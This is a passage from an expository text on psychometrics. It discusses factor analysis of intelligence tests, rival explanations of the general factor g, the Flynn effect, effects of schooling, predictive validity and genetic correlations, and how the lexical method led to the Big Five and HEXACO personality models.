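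With more than one factor, the correlations no longer determine the loadings. Suppose a crossword test loads 0.7 on a verbal factor and 0.3 on a spatial factor, while a map-reading test loads 0.3 and 0.7. If the two factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between the tests is the sum of the products, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The loadings can be drawn as points on a graph whose axes are the two factors. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, both tests load 0.71 on the first new factor, while on the second the crossword test loads 0.28 and the map test −0.28. The sum of the products before rounding is still 0.42, because turning the axes doesn't move the points relative to each other. A psychologist could describe these tests by a verbal and a spatial ability, or by a general ability and a contrast between verbal and spatial skill. More data on the same correlations could not favour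 either description.

Thurstone chose among rotations by looking for "simple structure", in which each test has substantial loadings on a few factors and loadings near zero on the rest. Preferring a tidy description is reasonable, but this criterion assumes that the mind is organised that way. To get simple structure, analysts often have to let the factors correlate. The factors then correlate positively with one another, as the tests do, and a second factor analysis puts a general factor above them. Thurstone's abilities and Spearman's *g* thus became two levels of one description.

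Hood (2008), in *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, illustrates such a hierarchy with nine imaginary tests in three groups. Two tests in one group have loadings of 0.72 and 0.63 on the general factor, and 0.35 and 0.31 on their narrower group factor. Their correlation of 0.56 is the sum of 0.45 from the general factor and 0.11 from the group factor. Tests in different groups correlate only through the general factor. Across all nine tests, the general factor accounts for about 25 per cent of the variance, and each group factor for only 3 to 4 per cent.

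The British-born psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general ability in another way. *Fluid* intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and *crystallised* intelligence is the knowledge and skill that a person has built up through learning. His student John Horn added further broad abilities, such as those for visual processing and memory. Both men used the theory to argue against a single general intelligence. John B. Carroll then reanalysed more than 460 sets of data and in 1993 proposed three levels: many narrow abilities at the bottom, about eight broad ones in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers later merged this scheme with Cattell's and Horn's. The result, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, generally has the same three levels, as Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) explain in *More Than "Just 1 g"?*

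This was real progress in practice, because test developers now have a shared catalogue of abilities, which Spearman and Thurstone lacked, and can check which abilities a new battery covers. But part of the theory behind the catalogue has failed. Cattell's account implied that genes should influence fluid intelligence more than crystallised intelligence. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) observe that studies have repeatedly contradicted this prediction, and that Horn himself acknowledged this. Psychologists kept the two labels because the tests within each group still correlate with one another. The model also combines the work of Horn, who rejected a general factor at its top level, with that of Carroll, who accepted one.

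It is also unclear which kind of test comes closest to *g*. In the two test batteries that Kaufman and colleagues (2012) analysed, fluid intelligence was the broad ability most closely related to *g*, but among the individual tests, those of crystallised intelligence had the highest loadings. Sarraf and colleagues note that others, including Jensen, have found the same conflict between levels. If *g* were the power to reason about new problems, one might expect tests of fluid intelligence to have the highest loadings at every level. A vocabulary test might load highly because learning words takes general ability over many years, or because vocabulary reflects schooling and reading that also help with other tests, and the loading would be the same in either case.

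### What could cause the correlations

On the most direct reading of Spearman's model, *g* is a cause of test scores. The equation xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ then means that raising a person's *g* would tend to raise all their scores, especially on tests with high loadings (λᵢ). Not everyone who uses the general factor accepts this reading. Humphreys (1994) wrote that the factor might be "no more than a mathematical dimension", and that it was not a causal entity and was unlikely to become one soon.

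The question is harder to discuss because psychologists use the letter *g* in several ways. Hood finds that they use it for a statistical factor, a person's score on that factor, a mental ability that supposedly causes the scores, and a test's loading on the factor. Confusing these uses can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, mental tests correlate less strongly among high scorers than among low scorers, so a general factor accounts for less of the variation among high scorers. Ulric Neisser once inferred from this that less intelligent people "have relatively more g". He confused how much of the variation within a group the factor accounts for with how much ability each person has.

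Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different cause in 2006. According to their *mutualism* model, abilities start out independent and become correlated because they help each other grow. A child with a good memory learns words faster, for example, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow explanations in arithmetic. The model borrows its mathematics from the study of species that benefit one another:

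dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The first part describes an ability xᵢ that grows at a rate aᵢ towards a limit Kᵢ, which depends on a person's genes and surroundings. The second part adds the help it gets from each of the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

For two abilities that help each other with equal strength m, this gives x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁. Solving these equations yields x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²), and x₂ is the same with the subscripts exchanged. Each ability therefore depends on both limits, K₁ and K₂. If the limits are uncorrelated and vary equally among people, the two abilities correlate at 2m/(1 + m²), or 0.38 when m is 0.2. With four abilities that all help one another and m still at 0.2, every pair correlates at 0.67. Factor analysis would then produce a single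 factor with a loading of 0.82 on each ability, even though no general ability caused the growth.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *process overlap theory* (2016) is closer to Thomson's, to which they acknowledge a debt. They also explain correlations by the mental processes that tests share, but they do not think tests sample them at random. Most tests, and tests of fluid reasoning above all, require *executive* processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Each test also needs processes particular to its content. The theory assumes that strength in one kind of process cannot fully make up for weakness in another, so the probability of solving an item is a product:

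P(correct) = P(executive processes succeed) × P(content processes succeed)

Suppose a person's executive processes succeed on half the items in a verbal test and their verbal processes succeed on 90 per cent. The chance of a right answer is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Perfect verbal skill would raise it only to 0.50, whereas executive processes that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would raise it to 0.81. People with weak executive processes should therefore do poorly on many kinds of test. Among people with strong ones, scores should depend more on particular skills, which would explain why correlations are weaker among high scorers. Thomson's random draws alone do not predict that difference.

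These explanations have led researchers to compare statistical models. A network model connects tests directly to one another and has no latent variable. It typically uses *partial correlations*, the correlations that remain between pairs of tests after accounting for all the others. In 2019 Kees-Jan Kan, Han van der Maas and Stephen Levine fitted network and factor models to scores from the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used test battery, and the network model fitted better. This counts against the factor models they tried. But overlapping processes or a more complicated set of factors could produce the same partial correlations, so a good network fit is not direct evidence that abilities helped each other grow. To observe growth, researchers would need to test the same people repeatedly.

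Researchers may never settle on one model through such comparisons. Van Bork and colleagues (2017), writing about the structure of mental disorders, argue that researchers should not expect to converge on a single set of factors when several models are very similar, and that the true model may not be a factor model. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, applies the same point to intelligence. He thinks mutualism explains the evidence at least as well as a single factor and fits better with the brain's complexity, but he considers the debate far from settled.

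In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi agrees that correlations cannot separate Thomson's model from factor models, but he suggests a possible test using the scores themselves. If two factors determine people's expected scores on ten tests, those scores must all lie on a flat surface within the ten-dimensional space of possible results. They need not do so if people differ in thousands of elements. The difference would be hard to detect because measurement error scatters real scores around their expected values.

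### Agreement among general factors

The best evidence that psychologists have converged on something comes from comparing entire batteries. Horn and Cattell expected the general factor, *g*, to differ depending on which tests a researcher included. Earlier studies had only partly answered whether it does. In 1987 Robert Thorndike built six batteries of eight tests each, added each of 17 further tests in turn to every battery, and compared their loadings on the general factors. The loadings correlated between batteries at 0.52 to 0.94, with a median of 0.83. This showed that a test's loading is fairly stable, but not that the factors were the same.

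In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) directly compared the general factors from three test batteries. Different psychologists had designed the batteries with different ideas about mental ability. One battery yielded no separate factor for spatial ability, and another yielded none for verbal knowledge. All three batteries, with 42 tests in total, were taken by 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart or the spouses of those twins. Johnson and colleagues fitted a hierarchy of factors to each battery. The estimated correlations between the three general factors at the top were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

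*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The sample was less favourable because the men were close in age and had a somewhat restricted range of ability. The batteries also contained many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The correlations between general factors were still at least 0.95, except for those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest was 0.77. That test has only four reasoning tasks, all very similar in form, so its general factor probably also reflects skill at that kind of task. Jensen (1986), in *g: Artifact or Reality?*, had already noted that the tests in a battery need to be fairly numerous and varied. Floyd and colleagues (2013), in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, also found strong correlations, using six tests and five samples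 of children and adolescents.

Some agreement of this kind follows from mathematics. Johnson and colleagues cite a 1938 theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks, which shows that when many variables all correlate positively, any two weighted sums of them with positive weights will correlate almost perfectly. Different methods of extracting *g* from the same tests therefore give nearly identical results, and this agreement is weak evidence that *g* is real. Johnson and colleagues' own result is more informative because each general factor came from a separate set of tests. Such close agreement was not inevitable, since Kaufman and colleagues found a high but clearly imperfect average correlation, 0.83, between a general factor from cognitive tests and one from tests of school achievement.

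The near-perfect correlations are between latent variables, from which the model has removed measurement error and the influence of narrower abilities, so a person could still get a different IQ from each battery. The batteries also shared some content. All three in the 2004 study included a vocabulary test, for example, and two included tests of rotating figures. Even so, these studies found the strongest agreement between measures in this field, and they make it very hard to maintain that *g* is an accident of which tests a psychologist chooses.

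Whether it is also evidence for a single cause depends on what the rival theories predict. Suppose that vocabulary and arithmetic form one small battery, and shapes and symbols another. Give each battery its own general factor, and let φ be the correlation between these two factors. The correlation between tests in the same battery is still λᵢλⱼ, but between tests in different batteries it is now λᵢλⱼφ. It follows that

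φ² = r₁₃r₂₄ / r₁₂r₃₄ = 0.168 / 0.168 = 1

The two batteries' general factors agree perfectly. In this small case, Spearman's condition is equivalent to perfect agreement between the batteries. Thomson's random draws produce the same table, so they also predict perfect agreement, but without any general ability. This is because both batteries sample the same pool, and tests from different batteries overlap as much as tests from the same battery would by chance.

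In the mutualism example, four abilities help each other equally, so every correlation is 0.67, whether or not the two tests belong to the same battery, and φ is again 1. Real abilities presumably help one another unequally, so the general factors of different batteries would not agree exactly. They could still correlate very highly if the batteries were broad, because each would include abilities from many parts of the network. A battery confined to one closely connected group of abilities would agree less well with the others. All three theories can therefore explain why the Cattell test was the exception.

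Mental test batteries are also much more alike than the methods that gave consistent values for Avogadro's constant. Their content differs, but in all of them people solve short problems under supervision, and their designers all tried to cover a wide range of abilities. The agreement among batteries is good evidence that broad samples of such problems lead to the same general factor, but much weaker evidence about why people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others.

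The theories differ more clearly about what happens when an ability changes. Suppose a teacher greatly improves a child's vocabulary. If *g* is a separate cause that the lessons do not affect, the child should do no better on puzzles with shapes. On Thomson's account, the child should do better on any test that uses the elements the lessons strengthened. According to the mutualism model, other abilities should improve gradually over the following months or years. Correlations from a single round of testing cannot show whether such changes occur.

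## What changes intelligence scores and what the scores predict

Evidence from outside the tests may help show whether a single attribute lies behind intelligence scores, which correlations between the tests cannot do. If there is such an attribute, anything that raises it should raise performance on many tests in a regular pattern, and it should also affect people's lives. Researchers have therefore studied how scores change across generations and with schooling, what they predict, and how they relate to genes.

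### Rising scores

An IQ is a comparison with other people. The publishers of a new test give it to a large sample of the population, set the average result at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and score everyone else relative to that sample. If the whole population improves, the average returns to 100 once publishers reset the scale with a new sample.

The philosopher James Flynn noticed that IQ scores were rising by studying people who had taken two tests, one with old norms and one with newer norms. They usually scored higher on the test with the old norms, so the earlier sample must have performed worse than the later one. In 1984 he calculated that Americans had gained 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, and in a 1987 article he added 13 industrialised countries (Warne, 2025, *Flynn Effect*). The gains ranged from 5 to 25 points in a single generation, and some of the largest were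 on tests of abstract reasoning, which psychologists had expected to depend least on culture. Flynn concluded that IQ tests measure something that is correlated with intelligence and has a weak causal link to it, rather than intelligence itself.

The usual summary of this *Flynn effect* is a gain of 3 points a decade, or 18 points (1.2 standard deviations) over 60 years. Someone with an average score today would get 118 on the norms of 60 years ago, higher than 88 per cent of people then. The average person of 60 years ago would get 82 on today's norms. If scores then followed the same bell curve around that lower average, 21 per cent of people would have scored below 70, the usual threshold for considering a diagnosis of intellectual disability, compared with about 2 per cent now. Fewer than one person in a thousand would have scored above 130.

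According to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*, Ulric Neisser similarly estimated that Americans in 1932 had an average IQ of 80 by later norms, with nearly a quarter of them appearing deficient. That many people probably weren't intellectually disabled, since most of them held jobs, ran households and followed the news. Either the tests exaggerate how much intelligence has changed, or they measure something that matters less in ordinary life than the word "intelligence" suggests.

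Old norms also affect individuals. In some countries, whether a defendant can face execution may depend on an IQ score. If average scores rise 3 points a decade, a defendant who scores 74 on norms that are 20 years old would score about 68 on new ones.

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 219 studies to estimate how much IQ scores have risen. The studies covered 271 samples and 3,987,892 people in 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose on every kind of test, but at different rates. The last column of the table shows the gain each rate would produce over 60 years if it stayed constant.

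| Kind of test | Points gained per year | Points over 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (reasoning about new problems) | 0.41 | 24.6 |
| Spatial (such as rotating shapes mentally) | 0.30 | 18.0 |
| Full-scale (overall score from a varied battery) | 0.28 | 16.8 |
| Crystallised (vocabulary and other knowledge) | 0.21 | 12.6 |

The rates of gain varied over time. Full-scale scores rose by about 0.72 points a year between the world wars and by 0.21 during the Second World War. Crystallised scores almost stopped rising after 1987, while fluid scores continued to rise by about 0.2 points a year. Pietschnig and Voracek also report larger gains on tests less closely related to *g*, but they assumed that crystallised tests reflect *g* most and fluid tests least instead of estimating the relation in each sample. This finding therefore largely restates the difference between the two kinds of test. Other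 batteries give a different ordering, so the finding is weak evidence that *g* stayed the same.

The cause of the gains is also unsettled. Longer schooling probably contributed, but studies that controlled for education still found strong gains, and scores rose even among children too young for school. Better test-taking strategies cannot explain all of the gains either, because substantial gains remained after researchers allowed for them. Some researchers have suggested that scores rose for genetic reasons, as more people married partners less closely related to them. By one estimate that Pietschnig and Voracek cite, this could explain only about 3 points in 50 years, even under ideal conditions.

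### Whether intelligence rose with the scores

A rise in scores is a rise in the attribute only if measurement invariance holds across the generations. In a model with one general factor, the average score on test i is

average score on test i = τᵢ + λᵢ × (average g)

where λᵢ is the loading and τᵢ, the intercept, is the score that the model predicts for a person at a fixed reference level of g. If the loadings and intercepts are the same in both generations, only a change in g can change the averages, and each test's gain must be proportional to its loading.

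The four tests from the earlier example had loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for shapes and 0.5 for symbols. If g rose by 15 points, the tests should show gains of 12, 10.5, 9 and 7.5 points. Suppose vocabulary instead gained 3 points and shapes gained 18. The vocabulary gain implies that g rose by 3/0.8, or 3.75 points, while the shapes gain implies a rise of 18/0.6, or 30 points. No single change in g can produce both results, so at least one intercept must have changed. This means that people with the same g in the two generations get different scores on that test.

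Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, tested for invariance across generations in five data sets. Three were Dutch: an adult Wechsler test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. The other two had already been published by other researchers. Invariance failed. Some, but not all, subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that people from different generations with the same level of the latent variable differed by a constant amount in their expected scores.

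Even when invariance fails, some of the gain could reflect a real rise in the latent variable. An analyst can estimate how much by allowing the intercepts of the biased subtests to differ, but must first decide which subtests are unbiased. In the example, an analyst who assumes that the vocabulary subtest is unbiased would conclude that g had barely changed, while one who assumes that the shapes subtest is unbiased would conclude that it had risen sharply. The scores alone don't favour either assumption. Choosing between them requires knowing what each test measures, which is what the comparison was meant to reveal.

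Even knowing exactly what had changed might not tell us whether people are more intelligent. Suppose people now reason much better about abstract patterns, have slightly larger vocabularies, and are no better at mental arithmetic. An expert who defines intelligence as coping with new problems would say they are considerably more intelligent, while one who defines it as the capacity to learn might want different evidence. The two definitions usually lead to the same conclusion within a single generation, but they may not across generations, because the abilities changed by different amounts.

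### Falling scores

Scores have more recently stopped rising or begun to fall in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (2021), a study of Danish conscripts, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. In the United States, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) found that gains among adults had slowed to about one point a decade on most parts of the Wechsler test.

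Norway has unusually good data because its armed forces have tested young men since 1954. The average score began to fall with men born after 1975. One proposed genetic explanation was that parents with lower scores were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested this with about 730,000 scores from men born between 1962 and 1991. They compared full brothers. If the explanation were right, the decline should not appear between older and younger brothers, because both inherit their genes from the same two parents.

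In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) report that both the rise in scores and the later fall appeared among brothers. They concluded that any genetic contribution was negligible and that the environmental causes had yet to be found.

Comparing brothers does not rule out a change in how the test worked, because brothers born years apart also took it years apart. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, point out that the armed forces converted the arithmetic section to multiple choice in the 1990s. This makes earlier and later results harder to compare, though it would not obviously lower scores, since candidates can guess. They also cite evidence that the section on figure patterns measured high scorers imprecisely, possibly because many were close to the maximum.

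Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, tested the Norwegian scores for invariance. The rise until 1993 came mainly from the figure patterns, and the later fall came mainly from word comprehension and numerical reasoning. They attributed neither to a change in the general factor. The average therefore did not rise and fall because a single attribute did. Still, three sections are a small basis for estimating a general factor. Three sections yield only three correlations, so within a single year an analyst can nearly always find three loadings that fit perfectly, and Spearman's condition needs at least four tests.

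The correlations between tests may also be changing. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold*, a 2024 paper, reports that they have weakened and suggests that people's abilities are becoming more specialised. In other recent samples, the correlations stayed the same or grew slightly, so this may not be a general trend. If it is, the general factor summarises people's abilities less well than it used to.

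### Schooling

Generations differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what raised their scores. The effect of schooling is easier to isolate. People who score higher also tend to stay in school longer, so a simple correlation between schooling and IQ is little evidence of cause. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) meta-analyzed studies that used three methods to address this problem. They included 142 effects from 42 data sets, with more than 600,000 participants.

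Three kinds of study suggest that schooling raises intelligence scores, by an average of 3.4 points for each extra year. Some tested the same people before and after they had received different amounts of schooling, adjusted for the earlier scores, and found a gain of about 1.2 points a year. Others used changes in the law, such as a higher leaving age, which made some children stay in school longer regardless of ability, and found a gain of 2.1 points. A third group compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but have had different amounts of schooling, and found a gain of 5.2 points. The results may vary so much because the three designs concern different ages and different tests.

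Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains from schooling in every broad category of ability they examined. School may raise a general ability, or it may teach many separate skills, since children there read, calculate, interpret diagrams and practise concentrating.

Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* They studied 1,091 Scots born in 1936 who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten varied tests at about 70. After allowing for the score at 11, they compared three models of how education affected the later scores: only through *g*, both through *g* and directly on some of the individual tests, or only directly on individual tests. The third model fitted best.

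This result is easier to explain if *g* is a separate cause that lessons do not affect than if mutualism is right. But the evidence comes from one group of people, who lived to about 70 and were willing to take part. Those who stayed in school longer may also have differed in ways that a single test at 11 did not capture. If the result holds more widely, education can raise a person's IQ without changing *g*, so IQ cannot be just a measure of *g*.

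### School marks and job performance

Intelligence scores predict success at school better than almost anything else. Ian Deary, Steve Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and Educational Achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children. A general factor from tests at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from national examinations at 16. Both factors are latent variables, which contain much less error than ordinary scores. Bettina Roth and colleagues (2015) combined 240 samples with 105,185 pupils and estimated a correlation of 0.54 with school grades, which are less consistent than examination results, after statistical corrections. Wahlkrantz and Melin report that the Danish conscription test correlates at 0.55 with level of education.

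Intelligence scores predict school performance partly because of how psychologists built the tests. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first widely used one, in 1905, to identify children who needed special education, so it had to predict schoolwork to be useful. Many later tests include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach.

Job performance is a more independent check on intelligence scores. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published what became the standard estimate, a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance. In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang and colleagues reduced it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Most of the difference comes from how researchers correct the observed correlation.

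The first correction is for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, the usual measure of performance. If test scores correlate at 0.24 with ratings that have a reliability of 0.60, the correlation with perfectly reliable ratings would be 0.24/√0.60 = 0.31.

The second correction is for *restriction of range*. If an employer hires only high scorers, the employees' scores will vary less than the applicants' did, and this lowers the correlation. Let U be the standard deviation among applicants divided by that among employees. If the employer selected directly on the test, the corrected correlation is

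r′ = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With r = 0.31 and U = 1.5, this gives 0.44, so the same data yield 0.31 without the second correction and 0.44 with it.

Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction too freely. In most of the studies, researchers had tested people already in the job, whom employers had usually not chosen by that test, so the range of their scores should have been only slightly restricted. But earlier analysts had taken the value of U, which measures the restriction, from studies of applicants and applied it to all the others. Sackett and colleagues recommend leaving the correction out unless researchers have good information about the restriction in a particular set of studies.

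In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth (2023) replied that restriction can be considerable even among existing employees, so omitting the correction makes the estimate too low. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (2023) objected on similar grounds. Sackett and other colleagues then analysed 113 studies from this century and in 2024 reported a corrected correlation of only 0.22. This result suggests that the older data, much of which is more than 50 years old, is a poor guide to present jobs, but it doesn't settle the argument about corrections.

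A correlation of 0.51 means that ability scores account for 26 per cent of the variance in job performance, while 0.22 means about 5 per cent. Employers have reason to care about the difference, but it matters less for the question of what the tests measure, because even the lowest estimate shows that the scores predict job performance to some degree.

### Genes

*A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing Across Diverse Cognitive Traits Inferred From Molecular Data* (Javier de la Fuente, Gail Davies and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the same genetic differences affect scores on different mental tests. The researchers used seven tests from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. The number of people who took each test ranged from 11,263 to 331,679. For each pair of tests, the researchers estimated a *genetic correlation*, which measures how far the genetic variants associated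 with higher scores on one test are also associated with higher scores on the other. They then did a factor analysis of these correlations.

A single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 per cent of the genetic variance in each test, with a range of 9 to 95 per cent. Some places in the genome were associated with many of the tests, and others only with particular ones.

These results make it unlikely that tests correlate only because of upbringing or familiarity with testing. But a genetic general factor need not come from a general ability. In the earlier mutualism example, two abilities help each other with a strength of 0.2. If a genetic variant raises only the first ability's limit by one unit, the first ability increases by 1.04 units and the second by 0.21, although the variant has no direct effect on the second. With many such variants for each ability, the genetic effects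 on the two would be correlated. Thomson's model also predicts a genetic factor, because a gene that affects one of the mind's elements would affect every test that uses that element.

The effects of individual variants are more informative than the factor. A variant that acts through *g* should affect each test in proportion to that test's loading on *g*, whereas the variant in the example has five times as much effect on one ability as on the other. De la Fuente and colleagues found some variants with broad effects and others with specific effects. The broad ones are consistent with a general ability, but also with a network in which some genes affect many abilities.

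### The barometer

Defenders of intelligence testing argue that this pattern would be very hard to explain if the tests measured nothing real. Jensen argued that *g* is related to things outside the tests, and so is not an artefact of factor analysis. Scores even predict how long people live, which a mere knack for answering test questions would not be expected to do. In a meta-analysis by Catherine Calvin and colleagues (2011), which covered more than a million people in 16 studies, a score one standard deviation higher in youth was associated with a 24 per cent lower risk of death during follow-up.

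Eronen accepts that the scores predict such outcomes but denies that this shows what they measure. He compares them to barometer readings, which predict storms without causing them. Intelligence scores could likewise be correlated with many cognitive, emotional and social variables that affect success at school in complicated ways. The scores would then predict success even if no single attribute called intelligence caused both the scores and the success. He notes that people's ratings of their own happiness, similarly, often predict decisions such as changing jobs or moving house better than socio-economic status does, despite long disputes about what happiness is.

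The analogy supports his point about prediction, but a barometer measures something specific, air pressure, and low pressure is part of how storms develop. A defender of intelligence tests could therefore accept the comparison and say that the tests, too, predict well because they measure something real. But the defender lacks the other evidence that exists for barometers. People could carry a barometer up a mountain, or put it in a jar and pump out the air, and see the reading fall. This showed that it measured pressure, which successful weather forecasts alone would not have done.

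A better analogy for Eronen's view is a postcode. It can help predict a person's health, exam results and lifespan, because neighbourhoods differ in income, housing, schools and pollution. These are real causes, but nobody would conclude that postcodes measure a single attribute. Likewise, the success of intelligence tests shows that they carry information about real causes, which is more than their harshest critics allow, but it doesn't show how many causes there are.

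The pattern of predictions could be more informative than their number. If *g* is the only link between the tests and an outcome, each test's correlation with the outcome should equal its loading times *g*'s correlation with the outcome. If *g* correlates with exam results at 0.5, for instance, the four tests in the example should correlate with those results at 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. If the symbols test, which has the lowest loading, predicted the results best, something other than *g* would have to be involved.

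Passing this check would be evidence against a loose collection of causes, like those behind a postcode, but not against Thomson's model. If exam results depend on a random quarter of the mind's elements, his formula √(pᵢpⱼ) gives √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.40 for vocabulary, and 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 for the others.

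## How personality came to be described by five factors, or six, or three

Unlike the problems on an intelligence test, a personality question such as "Do you enjoy parties?" has no right answer, so psychologists who study personality needed another way to decide what to measure. Many turned to the dictionary. They reasoned that people need to talk about the differences between them that matter in social life, so every language gradually acquires words for the most important ones. Under this *lexical hypothesis*, a full list of those words should cover the main traits without depending on any one psychologist's theory.

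### From the dictionary to the factor

Researchers who use the lexical method collect words that describe people, ask a large group to rate themselves or someone they know on each word, and factor-analyse the ratings, as Spearman and Thurstone did with test scores. They name each factor based on the words that load most highly on it. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves lively and sociable, those words will load highly on one factor, which the researchers will probably name extraversion.

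The method leaves researchers many choices, starting with which words to include. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert found 17,953 words for human traits in an unabridged Webster's dictionary. According to Johnson (2023), in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*, they suggested setting aside words for temporary states ("frantic"), value judgements ("worthy") and characteristics only remotely related to personality ("lean"). This left 4,504 words, about a quarter of the list. Many later researchers applied similar rules. Saucier (2009), in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, objects that being wicked or dangerous fits ordinary definitions of personality well enough, and that researchers who exclude such words in advance cannot learn what they might contribute.

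Researchers must also decide who should be rated. People who know a politician only through the media, for example, may use just two or three factors to describe him, according to *Unusual Configurations of Personality Traits Indicate Multiple Patterns of Their Coalescence*.

Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. *Big Two Supplemental Tables* describes a Polish study that narrowed 1,839 adjectives to 287. A factor's *eigenvalue* indicates how much of the variance it accounts for. When people rated themselves, the first two factors had eigenvalues of 9.41 and 7.98, while the third had only 4.47. The values then fell steadily to 2.58 for the sixth factor, and those for the seventh to the tenth were all between 1.7 and 2.

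One common rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which here would mean at least ten. Another stops where the eigenvalues level off, which happens after the sixth. Stopping at the largest drop would leave two. None of these rules would give five. More advanced procedures exist, but intuition and experience still influence how many factors researchers keep.

Finally, researchers have to choose a rotation. They can turn the axes without changing how well the factors fit the ratings, as with the crossword and map-reading tests earlier. Lexical researchers often use a rotation called varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and pushes each loading toward either zero or a large value. This gives tidy factors even if people's traits are correlated.

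### From sixteen factors to five

In 1934 Louis Thurstone asked people to describe someone they knew using a list of 60 adjectives, and found that five factors could account for the correlations among the adjectives. As Lewis Goldberg recounts in *The structure of phenotypic personality traits*, Thurstone never followed this up. He later derived seven factors from another psychologist's questionnaire scales.

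Raymond Cattell started from Allport and Odbert's 4,504 words. Nobody could factor-analyse that many variables in the 1940s, so he reduced them to 35, each with two opposite poles. His accounts of how he did this are sometimes imprecise and differ between publications. He eventually settled on sixteen factors, some of which he found only in questionnaires. The British psychologist Hans Eysenck thought far fewer were enough. He began with extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency to feel distress), linked both to the nervous system, and later added psychoticism, roughly a mixture of coldness and impulsiveness.

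Other researchers had trouble reproducing Cattell's factors, even with his own variables. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, who worked for the US Air Force, analysed ratings from several groups of people and found five recurring factors. Goldberg later called them the *Big Five*. They are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism), and a fifth that researchers have called culture, intellect or openness.

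Paul Costa and Robert McCrae arrived at nearly the same five factors through questionnaires, and called the result the Five-Factor Model. They did not reach it fully independently. Their questionnaire originally covered only neuroticism, extraversion and openness, and Saucier notes that Goldberg's work spurred them to add agreeableness and conscientiousness.

The psychologist Jack Block argued in *A Contrarian View of the Five-Factor Approach to Personality Description* (1995) that researchers had partly built the five factors into their data. Tupes and Christal had used variables derived from Cattell's selection. Warren Norman, whose 1963 study seemed to confirm their result, had chosen his twenty rating scales because they represented the five factors well. Block also thought that the five factors were too broad for a serious description of anyone, and that factor analysis could not determine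 which concepts psychologists need.

Costa and McCrae replied that the same factors appeared in questionnaires whose designers held other theories, and even in a set of personality descriptions that Block himself had developed. Goldberg and Saucier, in *So What Do You Propose We Use Instead?*, pointed to newer studies with much larger and more representative sets of words. These studies were a good answer to Block's charge about the selection of words, at least for English. Goldberg and Saucier also said the model was meant to describe the differences people notice in one another, not to explain them, which conceded that finding the factors did not establish what caused them.

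### Other dictionaries

If the five factors reflect human nature rather than English vocabulary, they should also appear when researchers start from personality words in other languages. Early studies in Dutch and German supported the Big Five, but according to Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009), researchers had readily found it in only 7 of the 15 languages studied by then. In Hungarian and Italian, agreeableness split in two and no factor resembled intellect. Of the five factors, only conscientiousness replicated well across the six European studies used in *Cross-Culturally Recurrent Personality Factors* (2005).

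Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues noticed that analyses with six factors were more alike across languages. They called their model HEXACO, for honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. HEXACO adds honesty-humility to the Big Five and changes some of the other traits. A hot-tempered person scores low on HEXACO agreeableness, whereas the Big Five treats a quick temper largely as a sign of neuroticism. Two psychologists can therefore both report a score for "agreeableness" and mean different things. Saucier examined eight studies that had kept evaluative words. None had replicated the Big Five, and he found six recurrent factors that matched the six-factor model better than the five-factor one.

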